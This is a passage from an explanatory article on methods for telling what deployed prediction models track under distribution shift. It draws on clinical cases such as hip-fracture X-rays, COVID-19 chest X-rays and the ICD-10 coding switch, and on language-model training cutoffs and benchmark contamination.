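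But a common way of analysing such data, a regression with a constant for each hospital and each month, can go wrong when effects grow over time, because it also uses hospitals that have already changed as a comparison group. Suppose new scanner software raises a hospital's mean score by 0.02 in its first month and by 0.08 from the second month, as technicians use it for more scans. One hospital installs it in March and another in April. Between March and April, scores rise by 0.06 at the first hospital and by 0.02 at the second. Using the first hospital as the comparison gives an estimated effect of 0.02 − 0.06 = −0.04, even though the software raised scores at both hospitals.

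*How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) investigates how often this matters in practice. Hull used AI agents to find and rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers, and compared the common regression with two newer methods that avoid the problem. The estimate changed sign in 12.0% of comparisons with one newer method and 14.9% with the other. Much of this disagreement was noise, and Hull estimates that the common regression would produce a statistically significant result with the wrong sign only 0.7% to 2.4% of the time.

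The newer methods also had larger standard errors, by 9% and 40% on average. Hull concludes that the problem may be less serious in practice than in theory. However, he left out analyses with fewer than ten effective clusters (roughly, independent groups), and someone investigating a deployed model may have only three or four hospitals. With so few, they can easily calculate each comparison separately, using as controls only hospitals that have not yet changed.

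### Sharp breaks, placebo dates and factors that should not respond

Often there is no second hospital. The investigator can then look for a sharp break in the scores on the date of the change, provided everything else that affects the scores changes gradually. Comparing averages over long periods before and after the change can make a gradual trend look like a break. If scores rise by 0.001 a day as winter approaches, the average over the 30 days after any date will be 0.03 higher than the average over the 30 days before it. Using three days on each side reduces the difference to 0.003, but a few unusual days can then dominate the result. A common compromise is to fit a separate trend line to each side and measure the gap between the lines at the date of the change.

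A break is hard to find if technicians install an upgrade one machine at a time. The break is also misleading if something else changed on the same day, as often happens when a company releases several updates together. More data around that date won't separate the effects of the updates, but analyzing machines that received only one of them might.

Placebo dates are dates when the factor of interest did not change. Repeating a comparison at many such dates measures ordinary variation, as in the ten-week comparisons described earlier. Using the same date in other years can also reveal other changes that recur at that time each year. Suppose the difference-in-differences for the two hospitals had been −0.05 in the previous March, when both kept their scanners. Their seasonal patterns would then evidently differ. If the seasonal difference was the same in both years, subtracting it from −0.12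 leaves −0.07 and reduces the scanner weight from 0.6 to 0.35. A placebo date can't reveal a one-off event that happened only on the real date. If the placebo estimates are very noisy, an average near zero is weak reassurance.

Another check is to measure quantities that the change should not affect. New scanner software can't change the ages in the hospital's admission records, so if patients' average age jumps on the day of the upgrade, the mix of patients has changed as well. An upgrade to the portable scanners should not affect the scores of images from fixed ones. If those scores fall too, something else is affecting both kinds of image, or the hospital has moved some patients from one kind of scanner to the other.

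The check's reliability depends on the factor chosen. Average age might stay the same even if patients become sicker, so it can't rule out a change in severity. A factor may also change for an unexpected reason. If removing portable scanners leads the hospital to transfer frail patients to another hospital, the average age of its remaining patients will fall. An investigator who thought this fall was unrelated to the scanners might wrongly discard a good comparison.

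### When people respond to the model

None of these comparisons works as intended if the model's own scores caused the shift. For example, staff might isolate every patient to whom an infection model gives a high score. If 40 of 100 such patients would have caught the infection and isolation protects 20 of them, the share of alarms that prove correct falls from 40% to 20%. In the records this looks like concept shift, or like a model that has got worse, although its scores were as informative as before.

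Responses to a model's scores can also change its inputs. Suppose doctors order more blood tests for high-scoring patients, and the model treats a large number of tests as a sign of illness. Those patients' next scores will be higher even if their illness has not changed. An investigator might see tests and scores rising together and conclude that sicker patients had arrived.

Difference-in-differences can estimate the total effect of the alarms if one hospital introduces them and another doesn't. But this total includes the effect of any changes in the doctors' behaviour, so it can't show what the model's scores track. Three other designs can help.

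- Hide the scores. Ötles and colleagues did not show their model's scores to clinical staff during the live year, so responses to the model can't explain their results.
- Use only the first score for each patient. Staff have not yet responded to that patient's score, though their response to earlier patients may still matter, for example by reducing infections on the ward.
- Show the scores for a random half of patients. Any later difference between the halves measures the response, as long as the treatment of one half doesn't affect the other.

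Hiding the scores deprives patients of any help the scores would have given, and it is impossible with a chatbot because users have to see its answers.

### When users choose their model

Chatbot users often also choose which model to use, which makes even very large usage logs a poor basis for comparing models. Suppose one model writes short summaries and another writes long ones. Half of the users rate the short summaries 0.9 and the long ones 0.5. The other half rate the short ones 0.3 and the long ones 0.7. If every user rated both models, each model would average 0.6. But if users choose the model they prefer, the average ratings in the logs would be 0.9 for the short summaries and 0.7 for the long ones.

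Drift can mislead in the same way. When a company releases a new model, the first people to switch may differ from those who stay with the old one, so a difference in ratings may reflect both the models and their users.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how to correct for this by combining a small experiment with a simulator. The experiment assigns models to users at random and records their ratings. The simulator reruns each model on stored requests. The value of model a for request x is then

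q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)],

where M is an output that model a would write for x, and r(x, M) is the average rating that such an output received in the experiment. The simulator supplies the outputs, and the experiment supplies ratings from people who didn't choose their model. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough to identify the value of each model. The logs aren't needed for this, and can only make the estimates more precise.

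The proof requires that the experiment cover the kinds of output the simulator produces and that its users rate outputs as other users would. The simulator must also receive everything that affected the original output, such as any documents the model looked up. The most restrictive condition is that users' hidden preferences can influence the output only through the recorded request. This is plausible for a single summary but generally fails in a long conversation, because a user's next message depends on both the user's preferences and the model's last answer.

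Jin and Syrgkanis tested how much the logs help, using 48 news articles and 20 models. Another language model had judged one stored summary for each pair of article and model. They built artificial logs and experiments from these judgments, then measured regret, meaning how much worse the recommended model was than the best one.

| Records in the logs | Ratings in the experiment | Regret using the experiment only | Lowest regret using the logs |
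|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The logs seemed to help when the experiment had 20 ratings but not when it had 200. Even the benefit with 20 ratings is uncertain. The size of the logs should not affect a method that uses only the experiment, yet that method's regret was 0.0170 with one log size and 0.0140 with the other. That difference of 0.003 is about as large as the apparent benefit. The last column also favors the logs because it shows the best of several methods, chosen after the results were known.

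An investigator who only wants to know what a model tracks does not need this experiment. They can rerun both models on the same stored requests and compare the outputs, without any ratings. The experiment is needed to find out how people respond to those outputs.

Chatbots may also provide some of the randomness without a planned experiment. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) point out in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that a model that chooses its words partly at random could have given the same user a different answer. If the operator logs one such alternative, and how likely it was relative to the answer the user saw, analysts can estimate how a feature of the answers, such as friendliness, affects users without measuring every difference between the users. If the probabilities are unavailable, analysts can draw more answers to the stored request from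 the same version of the model, since companies keep many old versions available for a time.

The resulting estimate is for friendly answers as the model writes them, so it includes the effect of length if those answers are also longer. Athey and colleagues argue that this is the relevant quantity for a company deciding whether to make its chatbot friendlier. For an investigator who wants to separate friendliness from length, it has the same limitation as a scanner weight that includes a change in contrast.

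## Cases from clinical monitoring

### Hip fractures in matched patients

A model can predict which hip X-rays show a fracture without detecting the fractures. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York, 3% of which showed a fracture. For each image they also had five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

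They passed the images through a network trained on everyday photographs, then fitted a simple classifier to the network's features for each of the 20 variables, including fracture. Every classifier beat chance, with an AUROC of 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for priority orders and 0.78 for fracture.

These figures show that the features encode the scanner, but they don't show that the fracture classifier uses it. There was reason to suspect that it does, because a model given only the hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve the prediction.

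Badgeley and colleagues then changed the test set without changing the fracture classifier. They kept all 207 test images with a fracture and paired each with the most similar image without one, then repeated the pairing using more variables each time to judge similarity.

| Variables used for matching | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All five patient variables | 0.67 |
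| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier may have done no better than guessing.

Matching imitates a shift that breaks a correlation. Suppose a hospital has two scanners and takes 1,000 hip images on each. Scanner A serves the emergency department, and 100 of its images show a fracture. Scanner B serves outpatients, and ten of its images do. A model that gives every image from A a high score and every image from B a low one has an AUROC of about 0.72, although it doesn't detect fractures at all. If the 110 fracture images are matched with 100 fracture-free images from A and ten from B, both scanners have a fracture rate of 50%, and the same model's AUROC is exactly 0.5. Its AUROC would also fall to 0.5 if the hospital started sending patients to either scanner regardless of their risk, while a model that detected broken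 bone would still do well in both cases.

One advantage of matching over real drift is that it changes only the mix of cases, because the images come from the same scanners and the same years. But matching can break only correlations with recorded variables, and the groups being matched must overlap on those variables.

The matching result also implicates the hospital variables only as a group. AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.52 when they were added to the matching, but the drop doesn't show whether the scanner, the department or the priority of the order mattered most. The classifier could even have responded to something unrecorded that varies with all three, such as visible frailty. Editing the scanner's marks out of the images would be a more specific test.

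Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on another hip-fracture model, from Australia, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, so this test was easier to pass. Still, in New York the image, patient and hospital variables together reached an AUROC of only 0.91, so a shortcut would have to be much stronger in Australia to explain 0.99. The Australian developers had cropped each image to the hip joint and kept far more detail (1,024 pixels a side, compared with 299), and 12% of their images showed a fracture. Any of these differences could have made the fracture itself easier to learn.

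### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Matching rearranges images that a hospital already has, whereas the pandemic brought images of a new kind. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, dating from 2016 to 2020. A classifier predicted 14 findings in each image, none of which was COVID-19. They looked for drift in two kinds of signal:

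- Image-based. A separate network compressed each X-ray into 512 numbers.
- Output-based. The classifier's 14 predicted probabilities served as a summary of the image.

A statistical test compared an earlier and a later set of images on either signal, or on the two combined, to determine whether the sets differed by more than random reshuffling would produce.

The combined signal raised an alarm when COVID-19 arrived and again some time after the first wave ended. The classifier's average AUROC across the findings stayed about the same throughout.

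At least two things had changed. From March 2020, many images showed cloudy patches in both lungs, which had been uncommon before, and fewer patients came to hospital for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. Either change could have triggered the alarm. The published pandemic result combines the signal from the classifier's outputs with the signal from the images, so it doesn't show whether the outputs changed or only the images did.

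Some indirect evidence suggests that the classifier's outputs shifted. Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts by adding more patients of one kind. In those tests, the output-based signal was nearly as sensitive as the combined one, which was usually more sensitive than the images alone. If the same was true in 2020, the classifier was tracking something that the pandemic changed.

The stable AUROC is weak evidence that the model was unaffected, because an average over many findings can hide a large change in one of them. With 14 findings, a fall of 0.14 in a single AUROC lowers the average by only 0.01. When Kore and colleagues raised the share of patients from one hospital site, aggregate measures changed by less than 3%, while measures for individual findings were more sensitive. The labels are also a problem because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. If radiologists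 began to describe lungs differently in 2020, the labels would have drifted along with the images.

Sample size limits what the alarms can detect. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of men, the test never gave a p-value below 0.1 with samples of 500 images, and with samples of 4,000 it gave one below 0.05 only after a 40% increase. The pandemic comparisons used 500 images each, so the pandemic was probably a much larger shift than any of these increases. However, the test was repeated over many months without a correction for multiple comparisons, and about one comparison in 20 would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed.

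A hospital with laboratory results could separate the two changes by comparing the classifier's scores for patients without COVID-19 before and during the pandemic, within groups of similar age and reason for admission. If those scores did not change, the new disease would better explain a change in the overall scores.

### Detectable, relevant and harmful shifts

An alarm can mean that the images changed, that the model's outputs changed, or that the model got worse. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built a test that distinguishes these three cases.

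Their two chest X-ray classifiers turn each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, h, and compute the outputs from it in one last step:

z = Wh + b.

The matrix W holds the weights of that step and b is a constant. Now add a change δ for which Wδ = 0. The outputs stay the same, because

W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b.

Such changes are easy to find, since W maps 1,013 of the 1,024 dimensions to zero. Badea and colleagues made six of them, three sizes for each classifier. A monitor on a compressed version of h raised an alarm every time, and a monitor on five of the outputs never did. The alarms correctly detected a change in the representation, but the model's outputs had not changed for any patient, so the alarms gave no information about what those outputs track.

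Less contrived changes gave a similar result. Badea and colleagues altered images in 30 ways, including brightness, blur, noise and rotation. The representation monitor detected 97% of the shifts, and the output monitor detected 52%. With unaltered images, both raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of comparisons, so over-sensitivity doesn't explain the gap. At the median alteration, about 87% of the squared change in h lay in directions that don't affect the five outputs. The other 13% was over 25 times what a change in a random direction would put there, so the alterations also changed the part of the representation that the classifiers use.

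Whether a shift was harmful depended on the measure of harm. The average movement of the predicted probabilities best predicted a rise in the Brier score, with a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average rise. For a loss of AUROC, the same signal did worse than guessing the average, partly because AUROC depends only on how the patients are ranked.

All of these shifts were artificial. Both classifiers also scored below the minimum AUROC of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, reaching 0.733 and 0.714 on the full test set. Two other networks that exceeded 0.75 gave the same result for changes that don't affect the outputs, but that result follows from the algebra anyway.

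A model's outputs are the signal to watch when investigating what it tracks. The image-based half of the Canadian alarm is therefore less informative than it seems, because it came from a separate network and could have gone off even if the pandemic had left the classifier's own representation unchanged.

### The change of diagnosis codes in October 2015

The American switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes mainly changed how staff record disease, whereas the pandemic changed both disease and the use of hospitals. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) followed the insurance claims of more than 18 million people a month from 2010 to 2017. In October 2015, the first month of the switch, 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes. The age, sex and insurance plans of the people covered barely changed.

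In two widely used systems that group codes into detailed disease categories, about 16% of the categories rose or fell by 20% or more at the switch. In one system, recorded heart attacks rose by 131.5% because it had begun to count a common type that it had previously put in another category. The other system already counted that type and showed no meaningful change.

This makes the switch a good test of whether a model tracks a patient's illnesses or the habits of the people who code them. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) used claims from the same source. The paper trained a neural network to predict heart failure or stroke in patients with coronary artery disease, using only predictions dated up to the end of 2013, and then tracked its AUROC month by month. The AUROC declined slowly at first, then rapidly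 between October and December 2015.

The network's only inputs were codes for past diagnoses, and it relied on them in a way that translation between the coding systems did not preserve. Lee, Yin and Zhang had converted every old code to a new one with the official mapping and kept only the first three characters, which stand for broad categories. Even so, some categories, including chronic ischaemic heart disease, became about twice as common after the switch.

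Codes also define the outcomes, which is a more serious problem. If doctors began to record heart failure differently, AUROC could fall even if the network's scores were as informative as before. Two pieces of evidence count against this explanation, at least for heart failure.

Ellis and colleagues found no large jump in the recorded prevalence of heart failure. They estimated a rise of 4.1%, with an interval that included zero.

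The other is timing. Lee, Yin and Zhang dated each case by the day of the prediction, and the diagnosis came 90, 180 or 360 days later. Even with the shortest delay, predictions made from early July 2015 had outcomes recorded in the new codes, so a change in the meaning of the outcomes should have begun to lower AUROC by July. The rapid fall started in October, when new codes first entered the inputs.

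The patients had an average of about 18 visits on record, so in October 2015 only the latest visit or two would have used the new codes. Either the network weights recent visits heavily, or something else contributed to the fall. Deleting the latest visits from stored histories and rerunning the network would help show which.

A hospital could make the test even cleaner by having its coders code the same old case notes in both systems, then running the frozen model on each version. The patients, illnesses and later outcomes would be identical, so any difference in the scores would come from the coding. Automatic conversion can't replace the coders, because only 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one match among the new ones.

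### Slow drift in intensive care

The slow decline before October 2015 is harder to explain than the rapid one because many things changed slightly and no major change happened on a particular date. Two studies of MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, show how much an investigator can learn from such data.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained networks on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested them, without retraining, on later patients. The networks predicted death, long stays, sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and the need for a ventilator. Sepsis predictions worsened most. On patients from 2017–2019, the old network's AUROC was 0.090 lower than that of a network trained on patients from those years. Both networks were tested on the same patients,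 so the comparison controls for later patients being harder to predict.

Consider 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, whose doctors act on any predicted risk above 10%. The old network would have missed four cases and raised 25 false alarms in its own period. In 2017–2019, it would have missed five cases and raised 32 false alarms.

The four networks received the same kinds of input from the same hospital over the same years, yet the gap was larger for sepsis and long stays than for death and ventilation. A general change in the data can't explain that difference. The sepsis network must have used inputs whose meaning or frequency changed more, or the recorded outcome must have changed more.

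Guo and colleagues didn't investigate what caused the decline. The new diagnosis codes took effect in October 2015, in the middle of the period, the share of white patients in the sepsis group fell from 75% to 62%, and treatments presumably changed too. To protect privacy, the database gives each patient's dates only as a three-year range, so nobody can check whether the decline was steady or happened all at once when the codes changed.

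Fernández-Narro and colleagues tried to recover more detail by assigning each admission to an estimated year, which may be off by one year. They trained a separate model to predict death in hospital on each of the 12 years and tested every model on every year. They then sorted the years into two groups twice, once by how similar the data were and once by how similarly the models performed.

Grouping the years by their data gave nearly the same split as grouping them by the models' performance. The data split into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and performance, measured by the share of deaths that the models correctly predicted, split into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The association between the two groupings was statistically significant for nearly every measure of performance.

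That test is less convincing than it looks, because it treats the 12 years as independent when neighbouring years resemble each other. Even if performance had split into an early and a late group at a point unrelated to the data, five of the 11 possible split points would have given a p-value below 0.05.

The position of the split is better evidence, because it falls close to the change of codes, and models did best on years from their own coding era. The death rate was stable, so it doesn't explain the pattern. Although the study set out to describe drift over a decade, its main finding is therefore about another sudden change in record-keeping, blurred by the uncertain dates.

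The codes mattered even though Fernández-Narro and colleagues merged them into a few dozen broad groups. Ellis and colleagues found only small changes in broad groups of diagnoses, but they did not study procedure codes. In the Boston data, some very common procedure groups shrank after the switch and others, such as imaging, grew, so procedures are a reasonable candidate for what the models predicting death relied on. A controlled test could take one frozen model from before the switch and replace only its procedure inputs.

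#### Two German hospitals

Years of drift don't always harm a model. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later patients, up to 2021. Neither hospital had a change of coding system like the American one during the test years. AUROC did not differ significantly between years for any condition at either hospital, and the number of alerts did not surge during the pandemic. They note that a sepsis model elsewhere more than doubled its alerts when COVID-19 arrived, and that the hospital switched it off. The same disease can evidently cause a much larger shift for one model than for another.

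Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates, changed for sepsis and delirium but not for kidney injury. This may be partly because the sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, which depend on coders' habits, while the kidney injury labels came from clinical criteria. Another possible explanation is that kidney injury was about ten times as common as the other two conditions, which makes its calibration easier to measure.

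### How well abrupt and gradual shifts isolate a factor

The invented hospital, where the portable scanner's true weight was 0.6, shows how much the speed of a shift can matter. Suppose its patients are slowly getting sicker, which adds 0.001 to the mean score each week, and the share of portable images then rises by 0.5, which adds 0.30.

If the hospital makes the change in a single week, it can compare the ten weeks before with the ten weeks after. The midpoints of those periods are ten weeks apart, so the sicker patients add 0.01, and the estimated weight is 0.31 / 0.5 = 0.62. If the hospital makes the change gradually over three years and compares the first ten weeks with the last ten, the midpoints are 146 weeks apart, so the sicker patients add 0.146 and the estimate is 0.446 / 0.5 = 0.89.

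Even a fast shift is still hard to interpret if several things change at once. COVID-19 arrived within weeks and changed the disease, the mix of patients and the behaviour of hospitals together. For the same reason, vaccination or admission policy could account for part of what SGShift found when Omicron spread. The best cases are those in which one mechanism changes quickly and the others are unlikely to change with it.

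A software upgrade on British mammography machines roughly tripled an AI's recall rate, the share of women it flagged for further tests. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AI then needed a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. With those thresholds, it would have recalled 91.4% of the cancers that screening found. This suggests that the upgrade raised the AI's scores overall more than it changed their ranking.

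*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. When the system then ran live at 12 sites, the team had to adjust the system's threshold because the data had shifted. The dates had changed, and the sites, women and machines could also have differed, so the need for a new threshold doesn't show which of these differences affected the scores.

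The switch of diagnosis codes falls between these cases. It happened almost instantly and didn't change the patients, so it separates changes in how disease is recorded from changes in disease itself. But thousands of codes changed on the same day, so the switch can't show which of them a model relied on. The live infection model in Michigan allowed a finer comparison, because its developers could replace one group of inputs at a time for the same patients.

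Gradual drift is more useful when its speed varies between sites, because a form of difference-in-differences can then compare them. For example, ten hospitals might adopt portable scanners over three years, some faster than others. If the model's score tracks the scanner, it should rise more at the hospitals that adopted more of them. The comparison fails if those hospitals also had the fastest-growing emergency departments, because either change could explain the rise.

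## Cases from language models: training cutoffs and live use

A language model's training data stop at some date, the training cutoff. People publish new programming problems, news and research papers after that date, and users ask about them. If a model correctly answers a question from before the cutoff, it may have worked the answer out or reproduced it from its training data. If the question is from after the cutoff, the model must have worked the answer out. So if accuracy falls sharply at the cutoff and the later questions are no harder, the earlier success came at least partly from recall.

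The cutoff suits a natural experiment because it doesn't affect how people write the questions. A contest website, for example, doesn't change its problems when an AI company stops collecting data.

### Codeforces and Project Euler

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023). They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021. In an earlier informal test, GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy pre-2021 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website, and none of ten recent ones.

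Roberts and colleagues collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. Each model wrote a program for each problem, and they recorded the share of the problem's test cases that the program passed. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. This count is a rough measure of how often a model could have met the problem in training. They then fitted the regression

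pass rate ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × after cutoff,

which estimates the effects of difficulty and GitHub presence separately for each period. The table shows how the odds of passing a test case changed with each one-unit rise in the logarithm of GitHub presence. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Odds ratio before the cutoff (95% interval) | Odds ratio after the cutoff (95% interval) |
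|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

GPT-4's ratio of 1.045 is a small effect, enough to raise a pass rate of 30% to about 31%. But its disappearance after the cutoff is better evidence of recall than a fall in accuracy would be. Accuracy could fall because later problems were harder, but that wouldn't explain why widely copied problems lost their advantage.

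The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is less clear because its two intervals overlap. All four intervals are probably too narrow, since the regression counts each test case as a separate trial even though one bug can make a program fail most of a problem's tests.

Another result in the study fits the recall explanation less well. When the models received only a problem's number and had to supply its title, GitHub presence made no difference in either period. If GitHub presence measured memorisation well, the titles of widely copied problems should have been easier to reproduce. Difficulty also lowered the pass rate in both periods, so recall can't explain all of the models' success.

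On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles, neither model solved any of the 72 problems published after the cutoff. The models could have relied on recall for the earlier problems, but the same result could occur if the later problems were much harder. With no successes after the cutoff, the regression can't estimate whether GitHub presence still mattered.

### Generated questions and fill-in-the-blank questions

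Researchers often treat a fall in accuracy after the cutoff as a sign of contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) challenged this practice in *Test of Time*. They started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from some of the papers into 1,643 questions, each with one correct answer and requiring more than five steps of reasoning. They then tested eight models from four developers, with cutoffs ranging from October 2023 to January 2025.

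Average accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher after the cutoff, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78. In physics, it rose for all eight models. One might have expected a fall, because training data often include such papers.

The interval treats eight models in two subjects as 16 independent observations. But the models answered the same questions, so if the later papers yielded easier questions, all eight models' scores would have risen together. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may have happened, because the number of papers is growing quickly and more of them may be trivial. The result is good evidence against a large fall but weak evidence of a real improvement.

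They also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five terms from each paper's abstract. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, three models' accuracy, as judged by another language model, fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points after the cutoff. An earlier study had found no such fall with generated questions from the same benchmark.

On 400 of the newer papers, accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 2.3 points. Those papers supply 2,000 blanks, so even if half were on each side of the cutoff, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points. The evidence that question format matters therefore comes mainly from the older benchmark.

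#### Rewriting the same problems

LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems labeled with their publication dates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear fall in performance on problems published after their training cutoffs. Zhang and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems so that each problem's original solution would still work. On the rewritten versions, the two models no longer showed a clear fall.

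This comparison addresses one of the main rival explanations, that the later problems needed harder algorithms. Rewriting a problem does not change the algorithm it needs, so if that explanation were right, the fall should have remained in the rewritten versions. The fall disappeared, which suggests that success on the earlier problems depended partly on their wording.

The rewriting may also have made confusing problems clearer, and the later problems may originally have been more confusing. Testing a model with a cutoff before May 2023, when the first of the 400 problems appeared, could help check this. That model could not have seen any of the problems in training, so if rewriting changed its trend too, recall would not be the reason.

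Rewriting had a less complete effect on multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia.

| Model | Change after the cutoff, original wording | Change after the cutoff, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

About two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's fall remained. This is unsurprising, since a model can work out an algorithm but usually not the winner of an election it has no data about.

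#### Tracing answers to training documents

Zhang and colleagues also used influence functions, which estimate how much an answer's probability would change if one training document had counted slightly more. For a document z, the estimate is

influence(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's loss on the document. The matrix G approximates how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable.

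The researchers chose OLMo2-7B-Instruct because its developers publish its training data. They took 40 papers from those data, wrote two kinds of question about each, fill-in-the-blank and generated, and ranked 10,000 training documents by influence. For fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases and in the top three every time. For generated questions, it ranked first in 17.5% and in the top three in 25%.

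The gap fits the idea that rewriting makes recall harder. But a fill-in-the-blank question copies its source almost word for word, and that overlap could raise the influence estimate whether or not the model needed the paper to answer. Generated questions were also still linked to their sources. The right paper ranked first seven times in 40, compared with once in 10,000 for a random ranking.

### What a fall at the cutoff can show

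The linear form used for scanners helps to explain how the same papers can produce opposite results. Let s be the share of earlier questions whose source was in the training data, w the advantage that exposure gives, and d the change in accuracy due to easier or harder questions. Then

change after the cutoff = −s × w + d.

Suppose the training data included 80% of the earlier papers and none of the later ones, and the later papers are easier, which adds 3 points to accuracy. If exposure adds 10 points on fill-in-the-blank questions, accuracy on them falls by 5 points from the earlier to the later papers (−8 + 3). If exposure adds only 1 point on generated questions, accuracy on those rises by 2.2 points (−0.8 + 3), even though the model had the same exposure in both cases.

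So a steady or rising score doesn't show that the training data left out the material, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If difficulty stayed the same, it shows only that success on questions of that format varied little with exposure to the material. This resembles the distinction between encoding a factor and using it. A falling score is also specific to the format tested, because a model that relies on recall for familiar wording may still be able to solve the same problem in new words.

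Even a careful comparison of performance before and after a training cutoff may reveal little about contamination. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) compares how well GPT-4.1 predicted research topics before and after its reported cutoff. The hit rate was only 0.016 higher in the earlier periods (interval −0.053 to 0.085). The paper does not conclude that its benchmark is free of contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty. It notes that an interval for the observed difference does not limit how large the effect of contamination could be.

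### Uncertain and multiple cutoffs

The comparison also requires an accurate cutoff date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) estimated cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find dates at which the average score changed abruptly.

For GPT-OSS-120B, the break came in September 2023, although OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 had two breaks. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to the declared cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its developer may have trained it mainly on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer data.

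*Dated Data* (2024) reports that sources within one training set may have different cutoffs. According to Pęzik and colleagues' summary of its findings, this is partly because web crawls contain outdated content. For example, a 2024 crawl may include the 2022 version of an encyclopaedia article.

Using the wrong cutoff date usually makes the fall in accuracy look smaller. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly if their sources were in its training data and 40% otherwise. Its data end in September 2023, but the investigator assumes a cutoff of July 2024 and compares the 12 months before that date with the 12 months after. Only three of the earlier 12 months were in the training data, so accuracy in the earlier period is (3 × 60% + 9 × 40%) / 12 = 45%. The measured fall is 5 points instead of 20. Training on a few documents from after the cutoff, which Roberts and colleagues note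 for GPT-4, has a similar effect.

Refusals alone can make accuracy fall. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of questions in the first period, 46.8% in the second and 95.1% in the third. Developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a stated date, even if some of its training data are newer. Investigators should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Questions that become harder or easier

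Roberts and colleagues found signs that Codeforces itself had changed. After the cutoff, the median length of test inputs rose from 18 to 38 characters for public test cases and from 21 to 27 for private ones. Longer inputs may be harder to handle, and this change was unrelated to GPT-4's training data.

A comparison group can help separate the effect of a training cutoff from a change in task difficulty. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on programming tasks with known dates in four languages. In Java, the model passed 52.0% of tasks from before the cutoff and 32.8% of later ones. In Scala, the pass rates were 35.8% and 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, the pass rate was low throughout and barely changed. If the tasks had only become harder, accuracy should have fallen in all four languages.

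The weakness is that a low pass rate has little room to fall. Java and Scala each lost almost 40% of their earlier rate. The same proportional loss would lower a 10% pass rate to about 6%, which would be easy to miss in a small sample. As with the two hospitals, whether the trends look parallel depends on the scale.

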